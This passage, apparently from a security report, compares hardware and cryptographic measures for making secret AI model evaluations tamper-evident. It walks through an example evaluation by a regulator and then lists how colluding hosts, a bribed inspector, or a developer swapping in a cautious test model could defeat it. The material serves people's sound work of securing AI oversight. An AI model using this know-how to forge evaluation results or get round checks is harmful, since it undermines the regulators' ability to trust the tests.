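| Measure | What it prevents or detects | What remains possible | Main cost | Available now? |
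|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay protection such as SecDDR | Replayed, altered or dropped memory traffic | Reading repeated values, unless the encryption also changes | New memory chips | No |
| Cryptographic integrity | Altered ciphertext | TEE.fail, and forging the measurement of one's own VM with DDRop | Less error correction | Yes, on some Intel servers |
| Start-up checks | BadRAM | Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop | Small | Yes |
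| Neutral host | Attacks by the developer on the server | Attacks by the host | Hosting and security | Yes |
| Processor register | Reports from servers at unapproved sites | Attacks at an approved site | Keeping the register accurate | Yes, for some servers |
| Attestation after the handshake | Relayed connections | Attacks on the TEE itself | Changes to software | Yes |
| Random sample on a second server | Large numbers of false answers | A few false answers, or collusion between hosts | Extra computing and sharing the weights | Yes |
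| Public log | Backdated reports | False reports submitted on time | Small | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | False answers, even on compromised hardware | Deploying a different model | Very slow proofs | For smaller models |

### The example evaluation with these measures

A regulator who wants to test a new model with 500 secret questions could combine several of these measures:

1. A university buys a TDX server with a GPU and turns on cryptographic integrity. It resets the server's keys, and an inspector checks the memory modules and seals the case. The regulator records the identifiers of the processor and the GPU.
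2. The developer publishes a hash of the weights in a public log.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the server's attestation report, its identifiers and the connection. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The evaluation program logs the start of the run. When it finishes, it logs hashes of all the answers and an attestation report containing the score.
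5. The regulator chooses 50 questions at random, and a second institute repeats them on an AMD server.
6. The inspector checks the seal again.

This arrangement makes forgery much harder for the developer. Extracting a key from one of its own servers would not help, because the report would carry the wrong identifier. The log prevents the developer from backdating a report, and changing 37 answers would probably be discovered.

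The university is now the operator. If it were willing to help the developer cheat, it could use an undisclosed software attack without breaking the seal. It could also bribe the inspector and install a DDRop device, which would let it forge a measurement even with cryptographic integrity turned on. If it changed only three answers, it would have about a 73 per cent chance of passing the random check. It could also copy the weights or give the developer the questions to train its next model on.

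If the second institute also cooperated, it could confirm any number of false answers. A government with authority over both institutes could order them to do this. The developer could also, without attacking the hardware, submit an unusually cautious model for testing and release a different one.
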